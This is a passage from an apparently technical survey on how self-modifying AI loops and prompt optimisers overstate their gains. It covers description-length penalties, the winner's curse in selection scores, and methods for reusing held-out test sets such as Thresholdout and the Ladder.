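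In the noise example, the total is the average of z² for the best predictor, which is about 12. This is slightly more than 3.3² = 10.9 because the best z-score is occasionally much larger than 3.3. The model with one coefficient has therefore used as much flexibility as an ordinary regression with 12 coefficients. Replacing the parameter count with 12 raises the AIC penalty from 2 to 24, and the predictor no longer passes.

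Measuring generalised degrees of freedom takes a lot of computation when the loop runs on a language model, because each nudge to the observations requires rerunning every proposal and choice. The measure also misses any influence the data had on the proposer outside the loop. For example, if the language model's training text described the data set, nudging the observations doesn't change what the model learned from that text.

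How far does all this apply to Wang and Buehler's systems? Their AIC rule has no charge for search, although with only two models to compare it hardly needs one. The description-length rule probably does charge for the choice of terms. Adding a term lengthened the formula by 33.9 bits on average, while stating a coefficient precisely enough for 1,171 residues takes only about 5. Even if the code left out the choice among proposals altogether, naming one of 388 would take 8.6 bits. That would cancel almost all of the first revision's gain of 9.0 bits but only a small part of the later gains of 37.3 and 54.3. (The true charge could be higher, because the later proposals depended on earlier results and the search could have gone down many other paths.)

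I'd put more weight on a different problem.

Neighbouring residues in a protein move together, so 1,171 residues carry less information than 1,171 independent observations. Of the last gain of 54.3 bits, 10.3 came from a shorter formula and about 44 from a better fit. On the scale of the noise example, 44 bits correspond to a z² of 61, which luck would practically never produce in a few hundred tries. But if, for illustration, five neighbouring residues carried only as much information as one independent observation, z² would be about 12, the average for the best of 1,000 useless predictors. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many independent observations the residues are equivalent to, which can't be determined from the description length.

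### A language that changes after the data come in

In the noise example, the 10-bit name kept the useless predictor out of the theory. Suppose the system can also revise its language, and gives this predictor a one-bit name. The other names have to get slightly longer to make room, but the theory doesn't use them. The predictor now adds 1 bit for its name and 3.3 for its coefficient, which is less than the 7.9 bits it saves on the data. The system therefore accepts it, although the error on new data with the predictor included is as bad as before.

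A system that revises its own vocabulary can shorten its description of the data it already has without getting better at predicting new data. A new concept is a short name for something that previously took longer to say, and the system introduces it because it helped with the data already in hand. Wang and Buehler's framework lets each vocabulary have its own measure of description length. It requires that results carried over from the old vocabulary take no more bits to state in the new one, or that the system record the increase as due to recoding. This protects the old results, but it adds no bits to account for the system choosing short names after seeing which ones would help.

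The final protein formula shows how much can depend on the language. Where the bracket is positive, multiplying out gives roughly

−0.13 + 0.51c + 0.22cm.

This expression has two terms in a language that only adds named quantities, and the second term needs a new quantity, cm. If the language has a product operation, the expression is a single term. Wang and Buehler count it as one term and identify the product of compliance and collective motion as the new element in the last revision.

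It's uncertain whether the coding language changed during the run. Wang and Buehler reconstructed the sequence of vocabularies afterwards from the theories the system had accepted. The program may have used one fixed way of counting bits, with products available from the start. If so, this part of the objection doesn't apply to the protein result, though it would still apply to a system that followed the framework as written.

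### A system that picks its own data

The comparison between the two theories isn't neutral, because the Breaker chooses proteins on which the incumbent theory is likely to fail. A deliberately hard test is usually a good one in science, though, and both theories are tested on the same data, so the system can't shorten its description by dropping awkward proteins.

Suppose two theories each fail badly on 10% of all proteins, but never on the same ones. On a random sample, neither would have an advantage. If the Breaker adds ten proteins on which the incumbent fails, the candidate does better on all ten and can easily end up with the shorter description length. It is still no better across all proteins, so this is a false acceptance, even though nobody tried many candidates or altered the language. The old proteins stay in the data, so a later round could correct the mistake, but only if the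 Breaker then finds enough of the new theory's failures.

It is also unclear what "new data" would mean here. In-sample guarantees apply to further items from the same source, but GPT-5.5 picks the data in response to the current theory, so the source changes whenever the theory does. For example, stage 2 used adenylate kinase, a protein known for its large hinge motion, in both its open and closed forms. A theory that describes such proteins well might not do well on a random draw from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. Wang and Buehler call the last batch a "mixed validation slice", but the Builder's search ran on data that included it, so it was not held out.

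### Errors that compress well

A scorer's random errors lengthen every theory's description and do little to favour one theory over another. But a pattern in its systematic errors is as compressible as a pattern in the world, so a system that minimises description length will tend to include that pattern in its theory.

For example, Ding and colleagues found that the wording of one option could give away the answer in the multiple-choice test LiveMath. A rule that picks such an option takes only a few words to state and is always right when it applies. It would pass almost any description-length test, even one that properly penalised search and used a language fixed years in advance.

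For proteins, the scorer is the measured B-factor. Wang and Buehler note that B-factors reflect static disorder, how crystallographers fitted the structure, and crystal packing, as well as thermal motion. If packing tends to make B-factors misleading for residues near a protein's surface, a formula that fits them will treat the packing effect as flexibility. More crystal structures would confirm the formula, and only a different kind of measurement could separate packing from flexibility. Chen and colleagues are entirely right on this point, because counting bits cannot distinguish a scorer's regular errors from the truth.

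### What an honest price buys

The objections about search and language can be answered. If the system fixes its language before drawing the data, the guarantee for short descriptions holds no matter how the search went. The system may also revise its language, as long as it first states the revision in the old language and counts those bits in the description length. Defining a new concept might take 30 bits and save 5 each time the theory uses it, so six uses would recover the bits spent on the definition. In the noise example, defining a short name for a predictor takes at least the 10 bits needed to identify it, and the theory uses the name only once, so the definition doesn't shorten the description.

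Under this accounting, L in the guarantee is the combined length of the definitions and the theory, both in the original language. If a 59-bit rule is either right or wrong on each of 1,171 independent items, then with 95% confidence its true error exceeds its training error by at most about 14 percentage points. This limit is loose but valid. With a fifth as many independent items, the margin would be about 31 points.

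Wang and Buehler's framework includes something close to the necessary penalty. It sensibly measures how much a revision adds by the number of bits needed to specify the new state, given everything carried over from the old one. But it measures length in the new vocabulary, so a language that gives its own additions short descriptions would make the revision look small. Wang and Buehler also say that the gains they report, such as the 54.3 bits, are differences between two refitted theories, not this measure of what the revision adds. Chen and colleagues rightly add that the extra bits needed for a revision don't show that the old system was incapable of the task, but a system can improve on new data even if it was already capable.

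The Builder/Breaker design also allows an easier check that doesn't require agreement on a description language. Each new batch of proteins (141, 428 and then 480 residues) arrives when the incumbent has been fitted only to earlier batches. Scoring the incumbent on the new batch before refitting would give one step of a prequential test. A candidate written in response to that batch would have to be scored on the next one. Testing the final theory would require one further batch, and someone other than the Breaker would have to draw that batch at random for the score to estimate population performance.

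### Compression and prediction in one system's records

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of evidence directly when a system has tested its theories on held-out data. Mao and Zou (2026) did this in *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, using a discovery program they had built. The program, which uses no language model, takes public scientific data, such as planetary orbits and spectral lines, and proposes formulas relating one measured quantity to others. It had accepted 252 relations, each because it passed a held-out test that typically required an R² of at least 0.5.

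For each relation, Mao and Zou divided the number of bits needed to state the data without the relation by the number needed with it, including the bits for the formula. A ratio above 1 means the relation compresses the data. The ratio was 1.0 or lower for 216 of the 252 relations (86%), so the program's written charter was wrong to describe compression as the common value of everything it learned. One predictor of protein structure reached a held-out R² of 0.541, about twice the 0.277 of the best symbolic formula, but its ratio was only 1.004.

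Mao and Zou conclude that prediction and compression are nearly decoupled, which can mislead. A higher R² still gives a higher compression ratio, but the ratio rises very slowly until R² is almost exactly 1. They record every value to a millionth of its standard deviation, which takes about 22 bits per value without any theory. A relation with an R² of 0.9 saves fewer than 2 of those bits, so its ratio is only 1.06. Over 1,000 independent values, though, it would save more than 1,600 bits, which is overwhelming evidence against a model that omits the relation. Under the same accounting, the final theory of Builder/Breaker would have a ratio of about 1.02. A ratio near 1 is therefore compatible with a large gain on a description-length test.

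Relations with high ratios were close to exact. All eight with a ratio above 1.5 were on a list of known laws and identities that Mao and Zou had fixed before ranking. Four of the eight were the same law, which relates a planet's speed to its distance from the sun, applied to different planets. The full collection of 252 relations has only 62 distinct forms, but the pattern remains when each form is counted once. The planetary data come from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates positions and velocities from equations of motion fitted to observations, so their nearly exact fit to a law of gravity is partly a result of how they were calculated.

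Mao and Zou found many relations that predicted held-out data without compressing it much. They could not have found the opposite case in their audit, a relation that compresses its own data well but fails on new data, because the program had admitted only relations that had already passed a held-out test.

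## By how much do selection scores overstate real gains?

Most self-modification loops keep the candidate with the highest score. That score is too high on average, even with a faultless scorer and a fair sample of tasks, because which candidate comes top depends partly on luck. Suppose that four rewrites of an instruction would each get 60% of all questions right. On 16 questions they might get 8, 9, 10 and 12 right. The loop keeps the fourth and records 75%, but on the next 16 questions that instruction will probably score near 60%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

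### A formula for one round

Hu and Tang model a single round in which K candidates face the incumbent on n questions. In their model, the measured gain of candidate k is

true gain + c + ηₖ.

The true gains of the candidates vary with standard deviation s. The error c is the same for all of them because they face the same incumbent. If these questions happen to be unusually hard for the incumbent, every candidate looks better than it is. The error ηₖ is the candidate's own luck, with standard deviation e. All these quantities are normally distributed and independent. On average, the measured gain of the top-scoring candidate then exceeds its true gain by

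(1 − h) × σ × κ + E[c],

where

- σ = √(s² + e²) is the spread of the measured gains within a round, leaving out the shared error;
- h = s²/σ² is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between the candidates;
- κ is the average value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen;
- E[c] is the average shared error, which is zero on questions that played no part in earlier decisions.

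The top candidate's measured lead over the average of its round is σκ. A share h of that lead is real and the rest is luck.

When four candidates are equally good, s and h are zero and σ equals e. If their errors are also independent and each question adds a variance of 0.1, e is √(0.1/n). With 16 questions, e is 7.9 points and the overstatement is 1.03 times that, or about 8 points. With 256 questions, the overstatement is about 2 points. So even if none of the four is better than the incumbent, a loop with 16 questions will record an average gain of about 8 points.

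Real differences between the candidates reduce this figure, because a better candidate then wins more often on merit. With s at 7 points, the overstatement on 16 questions falls to about 6 points. The shared error also reduces it, because noise common to all the candidates in a round can't help one beat another. In Hu and Tang's runs, roughly half of the noise in a measured gain was shared in this way.

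The greedy acceptance rule has the opposite effect, because it installs a winner only if its measured gain is above zero. A single candidate that is really 7.9 points worse than the incumbent, tested on 16 questions with the same variance, would pass about 16% of the time. When it passed, its measured gain would average 4 points, overstating the true change by about 12 points.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

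In Hu and Tang's main experiments, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions. Besides the TREC questions, the tasks were Banking77, where the model assigns a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each task had 600 held-out items.

In some runs, every candidate was scored on the held-out items, including those the loop rejected. On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites of the one-sentence starting instruction improved on it. Most later rewrites reduced accuracy. Depending on the model and task, only 4 to 39% of later candidates were better than the incumbent, and their average effect on accuracy ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a stronger model with 14 billion parameters to propose the rewrites changed these figures little.

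The researchers wrote down five hypotheses and a design for the main study before the first run. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the launch, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. The table shows the greedy rule's results, with each entry averaged over eight runs.

| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 selection items (points) | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy (points) |
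|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

With 16 items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points above. These differences include any gap that existed at the start, because a set of 16 questions can happen to be easy or hard for the starting instruction too. After subtracting that initial gap, Hu and Tang found that in rounds 11 to 20 selection scores overstated the gain by an average of 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

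A loop can achieve real gains even when its selection score is badly inflated. On TREC, the loops with 16 items improved held-out accuracy by about 14 points. On Banking77, held-out accuracy did not rise, while the selection score rose by 12.5 points. It would have been impossible to distinguish these outcomes from the selection scores alone.

The formula covers only the first round, when no earlier decision has used the selection set. Hu and Tang estimated the typical quality of proposals from separate pilot runs and allowed for only apparent gains being accepted. For changes accepted in the first round, the formula predicts an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The close match at 16 items is partly a coincidence, because errors in different settings cancelled out. For the small model on TREC, the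 observed overstatement was 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9, and on Banking77 it was 12.9 against 7.0, though each observed figure comes from only a handful of accepted changes.

Several of the five hypotheses failed. The prediction that larger selection sets would bring the final score closer to held-out accuracy had the most support, although on Banking77 the gap narrowed by 10.5 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). Larger sets also led to larger held-out gains on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. In three exploratory runs on Banking77, loops with 16 items had ended an average of 5.4 points below the starting instruction. A loss that large did not recur in the main study, where the average change was −0.6 points and four of the eight runs lost accuracy. The last two hypotheses, which predicted that stricter acceptance rules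 would beat the greedy rule, also failed.

### Newer models and other optimisers

The instruction "Classify the question." is easy to improve, and with the newer Qwen3.5-4B model the first rewrite produced nearly all of the final gain. Hu and Tang therefore restarted that model's loop from competent instructions it had written earlier, such as the 80-word one for TREC.

They also tested two published prompt optimisers: GEPA, which keeps a pool of candidates, and MIPROv2, which writes a fixed list of instructions and then searches among them. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts.

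| Search | Task | 16 items: gain on selection set / held-out gain | 256 items: gain on selection set / held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start | TREC | 14.8 / −1.5 | 6.0 / 4.6 |
| | Banking77 | 11.7 / 0.2 | 3.6 / 2.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 45.0 / 18.5 | 17.0 / 19.0 |
| | Banking77 | 22.5 / 3.7 | 4.5 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
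| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| | Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

The loop figures average eight runs, and the other rows average five. Hu and Tang added the last four loop runs after seeing the results of the first four, so they treat the combined tests as exploratory. These results concern the scores that GEPA uses to choose its winner. They don't discredit GEPA's published gains, which Agrawal and colleagues measured on separate test sets.

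With 16 items, GEPA's overstatement from the one-sentence start was 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. The one-round formula, with K set to the size of the pool, predicts only 14.1 and 12.6, presumably because the candidates in the pool had already passed through the same selection set.

Using more selection items made GEPA's scores much more accurate but did not improve its prompts. In each comparison in the table, GEPA has a fixed number of scored attempts. Starting from the one-sentence prompt, that was enough to test 91 candidates with 16 items but only 9 with 256, so the small set allowed a much wider search. MIPROv2 chooses from nearly the same list of candidates whatever the size of the selection set, so it is a cleaner test of selection itself. On TREC, the larger set doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain.

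Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, where they applied GEPA to an agent that writes research reports with citations and runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On the 24 validation tasks that GEPA used for selection, the average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, so about 12 of the 20 points gained in validation did not carry over. Answers copied from training questions made up nearly half of the winning prompt, but they do not seem to explain the gap. They did not raise scores even on those questions, and the validation tasks shared no topics with the training questions.

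Lumer and colleagues attribute the overstatement to selecting on a small sample with a noisy judge. GEPA had only seven programs to choose from, counting the original. For seven equally good programs and 24 tasks, the formula gives an overstatement of 12 points only if each task adds a variance of about 0.2, which is as high as any in Hu and Tang's runs. A variance that high is plausible here because a wrong answer reduces the whole score for a task to zero.

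Shorter searches tend to show smaller gaps. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for smaller models over at most three rounds. In the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 on held-out ones. Three of the 12 runs with a higher validation score did worse on the held-out test. *SPLICE* (2026), which describes another prompt optimiser, reports a sentiment-labelling case where almost none of the validation gain remained on the test set. The chosen prompt scored 59.9% on validation against 54.0% for the starting prompt, but 56.3% against 56.2% on the test set.

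### Stricter acceptance rules

If luck gets bad changes accepted, a rule that demands stronger evidence should help. Hu and Tang tried three such rules:

- McNemar's test looks only at the questions on which the two versions disagree, and accepts the candidate if its wins outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
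- The Bayes gate uses pilot runs to estimate how good proposals usually are, shrinks each measured gain accordingly, and accepts a candidate if the shrunken gain is still above zero.

None of the alternative rules beat the greedy rule over whole runs in the planned comparisons with 16 items. The Bayes gate ended 2.1 points lower than the greedy rule on average across the four settings, with a 95% interval for the difference from −4.3 to +0.1. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.2. On TREC, McNemar's test ended 7.4 points lower with the small model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one.

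With only 16 questions, McNemar's test can hardly ever accept a change. At the 5% level a candidate needs five wins and no losses, but a rewrite that is 10 points better gains fewer than two questions on average. In eight runs of the 7B model on TREC, the test accepted one change, while the greedy rule accepted 19, three of them harmful. A few large improvements were available early on that task, and missing them did far more damage than accepting some bad changes. A stricter test may work better where there is less to gain. On GSM8K with 64 items, McNemar's test finished at +2.7 points and the greedy rule at −1.1, though with eight runs each this difference could be chance.

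The Bayes gate looks better when judged one decision at a time. When Hu and Tang replayed recorded candidates on fresh sets of 16 questions, greedy decisions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while the gate's decisions raised it by 0.28. This was mainly because the gate accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. It was no better at telling good changes from bad, since close to 60% of the changes each rule accepted were harmful.

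*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment with similar implications. Checking new prompts on validation items clearly helped when the optimiser wrote five variants at a time (p = 0.0014), but had no detectable benefit when it wrote one (p = 0.44). The benefit seems to have come mostly from having more prompts to choose from, and less from blocking bad ones.

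### Lock-in

The greedy rule may also be stricter in practice than it appears, because a real loop keeps using the same selection set. Suppose the incumbent would get 60% of all questions right but got 75% on the 16 in the selection set. A candidate that would get 65% overall is a real improvement, but on average it will also score about 65% on these 16 questions, so it appears 10 points worse and the loop rejects it. The loop will reject most moderate improvements in this way until the set changes, which Hu and Tang call lock-in.

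An incumbent whose selection score is inflated by luck keeps out bad candidates as well as good ones, and after the first round most candidates are bad. How many it keeps out also depends on how the proposer rewrites the incumbent to produce candidates. If a candidate gives the same answers as the incumbent to many of the questions, its score includes part of the same luck, and the incumbent's advantage is smaller.

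Some of Hu and Tang's data fit this account. With 16 items, when the incumbent had itself won on the same set, selection scores overstated the gains from accepted changes by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh questions. Acceptances also became rarer. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, 61% of first-round candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, compared with 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20.

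The loops may have missed real improvements in those late rounds. On the held-out items, 16% of the late candidates did better than the incumbent, far more than 1.7%. But nearly all of them were ahead by less than 1.8 points, which is within one standard error of zero even with 600 items. Only 2.3% were ahead by more. The rest may be small improvements that lock-in blocked, or no improvements at all.

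Drawing a new selection set every round would prevent lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with three runs on TREC and 64 items. The loops with new sets accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but their final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Of the changes they accepted, 39% were harmful, compared with 25% for the other loops, though the numbers are too small for that difference to be significant. The loops with new sets also had fewer valid candidates per round, which makes the comparison less reliable.

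*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) gives a theoretical analysis of simple random search with noisy scores. It finds that the search does better if it never rescores the current solution. Each rescoring is another chance for a good solution to look bad and be replaced by a worse one, and near the optimum there are many worse ones. A language model's rewrites differ from the small random changes in that analysis, so this is at most an analogy. Lock-in could be protecting these loops as much as it holds them back, but no experiment has yet isolated its effect, for instance by changing only how lucky the incumbent's score was.

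### How many unseen items a claim needs

Measuring a gain on held-out items removes the winner's curse, but not the ordinary noise of a finite sample. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as a common minimum. Such a test finds a significant difference 5% of the time when the true difference is zero, and 80% of the time when there is a real gain of the size it was designed to detect.

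To count as significant, a measured gain has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real gain to clear that line four times out of five, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. The standard error is again √(v/n), with v equal to the rate of disagreement minus the square of the gain d. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d².

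Kotawala (2026) uses this formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* to check whether the gaps on public leaderboards are large enough to be meaningful. If the two versions disagree on 10% of items and the real gain is 2 points, v is 0.0996 and n is about 1,950.

| Real gain | Items needed if the versions disagree on 10% | Items needed if they disagree on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 23,500 |
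| 2 points | 1,950 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 930 |

Mitra and Mahmud found that 6% to 35% of test items switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the starting and final prompts. In one case, 17 of 49 answers switched, for a net loss of one correct answer.

These numbers apply when both versions answer the same questions. If each version answered its own set of questions and got about 70% right, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 8,000 questions per version, because differences in difficulty between the sets would add to the noise. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the formula for shared questions typically required less than half as many questions as the usual formula for separate sets.

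The items must also be independent. The reading test DROP asks many questions about each passage, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error of a model's score three times as large. A test with that much overlap would need nine times as many questions to be as precise as one with independent questions.

Hu and Tang suggest a check that takes much less compute: scoring the starting instruction and the current one, after the search, on 64 items that the loop has never used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used for scoring in a twenty-round loop with 16 selection items and four candidates. Across 151 such runs, the selection set overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The 64-item check removed the average bias and cut the typical error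 to 5.7 points.

The average real gain in those runs was 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 is still about as large as the gain itself. For a single run, the check can expose a claimed gain of 25 points when the real gain is 2, but it can't distinguish a gain of 5 points from none. The check is more useful across many runs of the same loop. With 30 runs, each checked on its own 64 items, the error of the average gain would be about 1 point.

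## How often can the same held-out set be used?

The 64-item check works because the loop has never used those items. Changing the loop in response to the result and then checking it on the same items would be adaptive reuse, which means scoring new candidates on a set whose earlier results helped shape them.

Some self-modifying systems reuse a held-out set by design. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) presents an agent that rewrites its own notes and instructions, and commits a rewrite only if it improves the score on held-out tasks. The paper claims that such a loop "cannot do worse than not evolving at all". That is true of the score on those tasks, but not necessarily of population performance, because the held-out tasks serve as a selection set. The rule is still much better than having none. Without it, the agent solved every task it had evolved on and then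 scored 33 points lower on the test tasks.

### Scoring 60% without reading the questions

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly reuse can go wrong in machine learning competitions like those on the website Kaggle. Competitors submit answers to a set of questions, see their score on a public leaderboard, and submit again.

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no questions and one competitor never reads them.

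1. She submits 2,000 lists of random answers. Their scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√10,000, or half a percentage point.
2. She keeps the 1,000 or so lists that scored above 50%. The upper half of a normal distribution lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, so these lists average 50.4%.
3. For each question, she submits the answer that most of the 1,000 lists give. Each list has a 50.4% chance of being right, so the right answer gets 504 votes on average. The count varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 16, and the average is only 4 votes above a tie, so the right answer wins on about 60% of the questions.

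The leaderboard now shows 60%. On new questions her accuracy is 50%, since her answers to those are still coin tosses.

If she keeps k lists and there are n questions, the score is overstated by about √(k/n)/π, as long as k is much smaller than n. Keeping 10,000 lists would bring the score to about 79%. Picking the best of the 2,000 lists would have given only about 51.7%, so most of the overstatement comes from combining lists. Each kept list carries a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines 1,000 of them. She has fitted a model to the held-out set without seeing any of its answers. Coarser scores wouldn't stop her, because Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even when each score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point here.

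Even a careful analyst can overfit a held-out set by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example has 10,000 attributes and a label, all random. She keeps an attribute only if it correlates with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. About 500 useless attributes pass by luck. She then gives each of them one vote on the label, and the resulting classifier scores over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. She checked the attributes against the held-out set as a precaution, but selecting them this way made the classifier's score on that set unreliable. A proposer that merges all the rules that once raised the selection score into a single prompt runs the same risk.

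### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the held-out set. She can do whatever she likes with the training data. When she wants to check something, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program, called Thresholdout, does the following:

- It computes the accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
- If the two differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points, it returns the training accuracy, which she could have worked out herself. It adds random noise to the threshold, so that she can't locate the boundary exactly.
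- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
- When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one held-out item would hardly change the probability of any answer. The answers, and anything she builds from them, therefore reveal little about the quirks of particular items. The voting attack relies on detecting differences of half a point, which the threshold and the noise hide.

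In the simulation, this stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, she still found a good classifier.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in the number of held-out items, provided that few questions use up budget. But with the constants in the theorem, 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence require about 69 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues say that these constants are not meant for direct application, and their simulation used much smaller ones. The simulation therefore shows only that the method worked against one particular analyst, while the theorem covers every analyst.

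### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder needs less data because it offers a weaker guarantee. The organiser compares each submission with the best score so far. If the submission beats that score by more than a fixed margin, the organiser announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score, so the competitor doesn't learn how far short the submission fell.

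This defeats the voting attack, which relies only on learning whether each list scored above 50%. Half of the 2,000 lists did, so the ordinary leaderboard gave her 1,000 useful hints. Under the Ladder, a list helps her only if it beats every earlier one. Even with no margin, that happens only about eight times in 2,000 random lists. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 questions, the ordinary leaderboard showed a strong bias, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of that many random lists.

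The proof counts the possible records of a competition. If the margin is 5 points, the best score can rise at most about 20 times, and the record consists only of when it rose and what the new scores were. A competitor who reacts only to this record can't submit more different things than there are possible records, so the guarantee for short descriptions covers everything she might have submitted. The organiser's figure is then close to the true performance of the best submission so far, with an error that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3). Halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a randomised version with a rate of n^(−0.4), for which halving the error takes less than six times as much data.

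Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed margin, which announces a score if the improvement exceeds one standard error. When they tried it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the top ten hardly changed, so honest competitors would have lost very little.

The guarantee covers one sequence of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor has. A developer who restarts a loop ten times on the same selection set and learns from each run is in much the same position as a competitor with ten accounts.

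The table compares the data that the proofs require for 1,000 candidates, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence.

| Method | What the developer learns | Held-out items needed |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates fixed before the first score | Every score | 2,100 |
| Ladder | The best score so far | about 350,000 |
| A new set for each candidate | Every score | 2.1 million in total |
| Reusable holdout with a budget of 10 | Every score, until the budget runs out | about 69 million |

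On these figures, the reusable holdout needs less data than fresh sets only when there are more than about 30,000 candidates. The figures are all worst cases, and much less data may be enough if the proposer isn't adversarial.

Hardt and Ullman, in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), and Steinke and Ullman, in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), proved that there is a limit to how many questions any practical program can answer accurately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no program that runs in a practical amount of time can accurately answer more than about n² questions from a hostile analyst who knows the true distribution and chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. This limit doesn't apply to the Ladder, because the Ladder doesn't give a score for every submission.

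With 10,000 items, n² is 100 million, far more candidates than a self-modification loop would score. The voting attack therefore matters more to such loops than this limit does, because it does serious damage after 2,000 submissions.

### A new set for every version

The simplest remedy is to draw new items for each test. Every score is then an ordinary held-out score, and the developer can freely study the errors on each set after using it. The developer still has to decide when to stop.

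Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, describes a program that replaces personal details in a document with placeholders before the document goes to a language model, then restores the details in the answer. He planned to run one held-out set once, but ended up generating seven. After each of the first six, he analysed the errors and changed the program, so each set became development data for the next version.

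Version 0.4 met all five of his thresholds on the sixth set. After that run, he found that the program stored some Russian surnames wrongly, an error that his scoring program couldn't detect. He fixed the program, added a sixth threshold for names, and generated a seventh set. Before running the program on it, he published the set's files, his decision rules, and a commitment to make it the last set and to report the result whatever it was. The program left a whole personal detail visible in 0.3% of the Russian documents and 0.2% of the English ones, compared with 61% and 58% for the best existing tools. It restored 94.6% of the placeholders for Russian names, below the new threshold of 99%.

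Only the seventh set had a stopping rule. Without one, a developer can keep generating sets until a version passes and then report that set, and nobody else can tell whether the developer had planned to stop there. Beskorovainyi counts a threshold as met only if the whole 95% interval is on the right side of it. A version exactly at the threshold would pass by luck about 2.5% of the time, so if seven such versions were each tested on a fresh set, the chance of at least one pass would be 16%. Each score would be unbiased, but the developer would have chosen which one to report because it passed.

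All seven sets also came from the same document generator, which he had written himself, and he did not test real documents.

### Years of reuse with little overfitting

Reusing popular test sets has done much less harm than the worst-case theory would suggest. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures that researchers have used for many years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new pictures, but the ranking of the models was almost unchanged, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, the best models should have lost much of their lead, since their designers had learned the most from the old scores. Recht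 and colleagues think that the new pictures were slightly harder. An earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had also found no overfitting from tuning on the test set.

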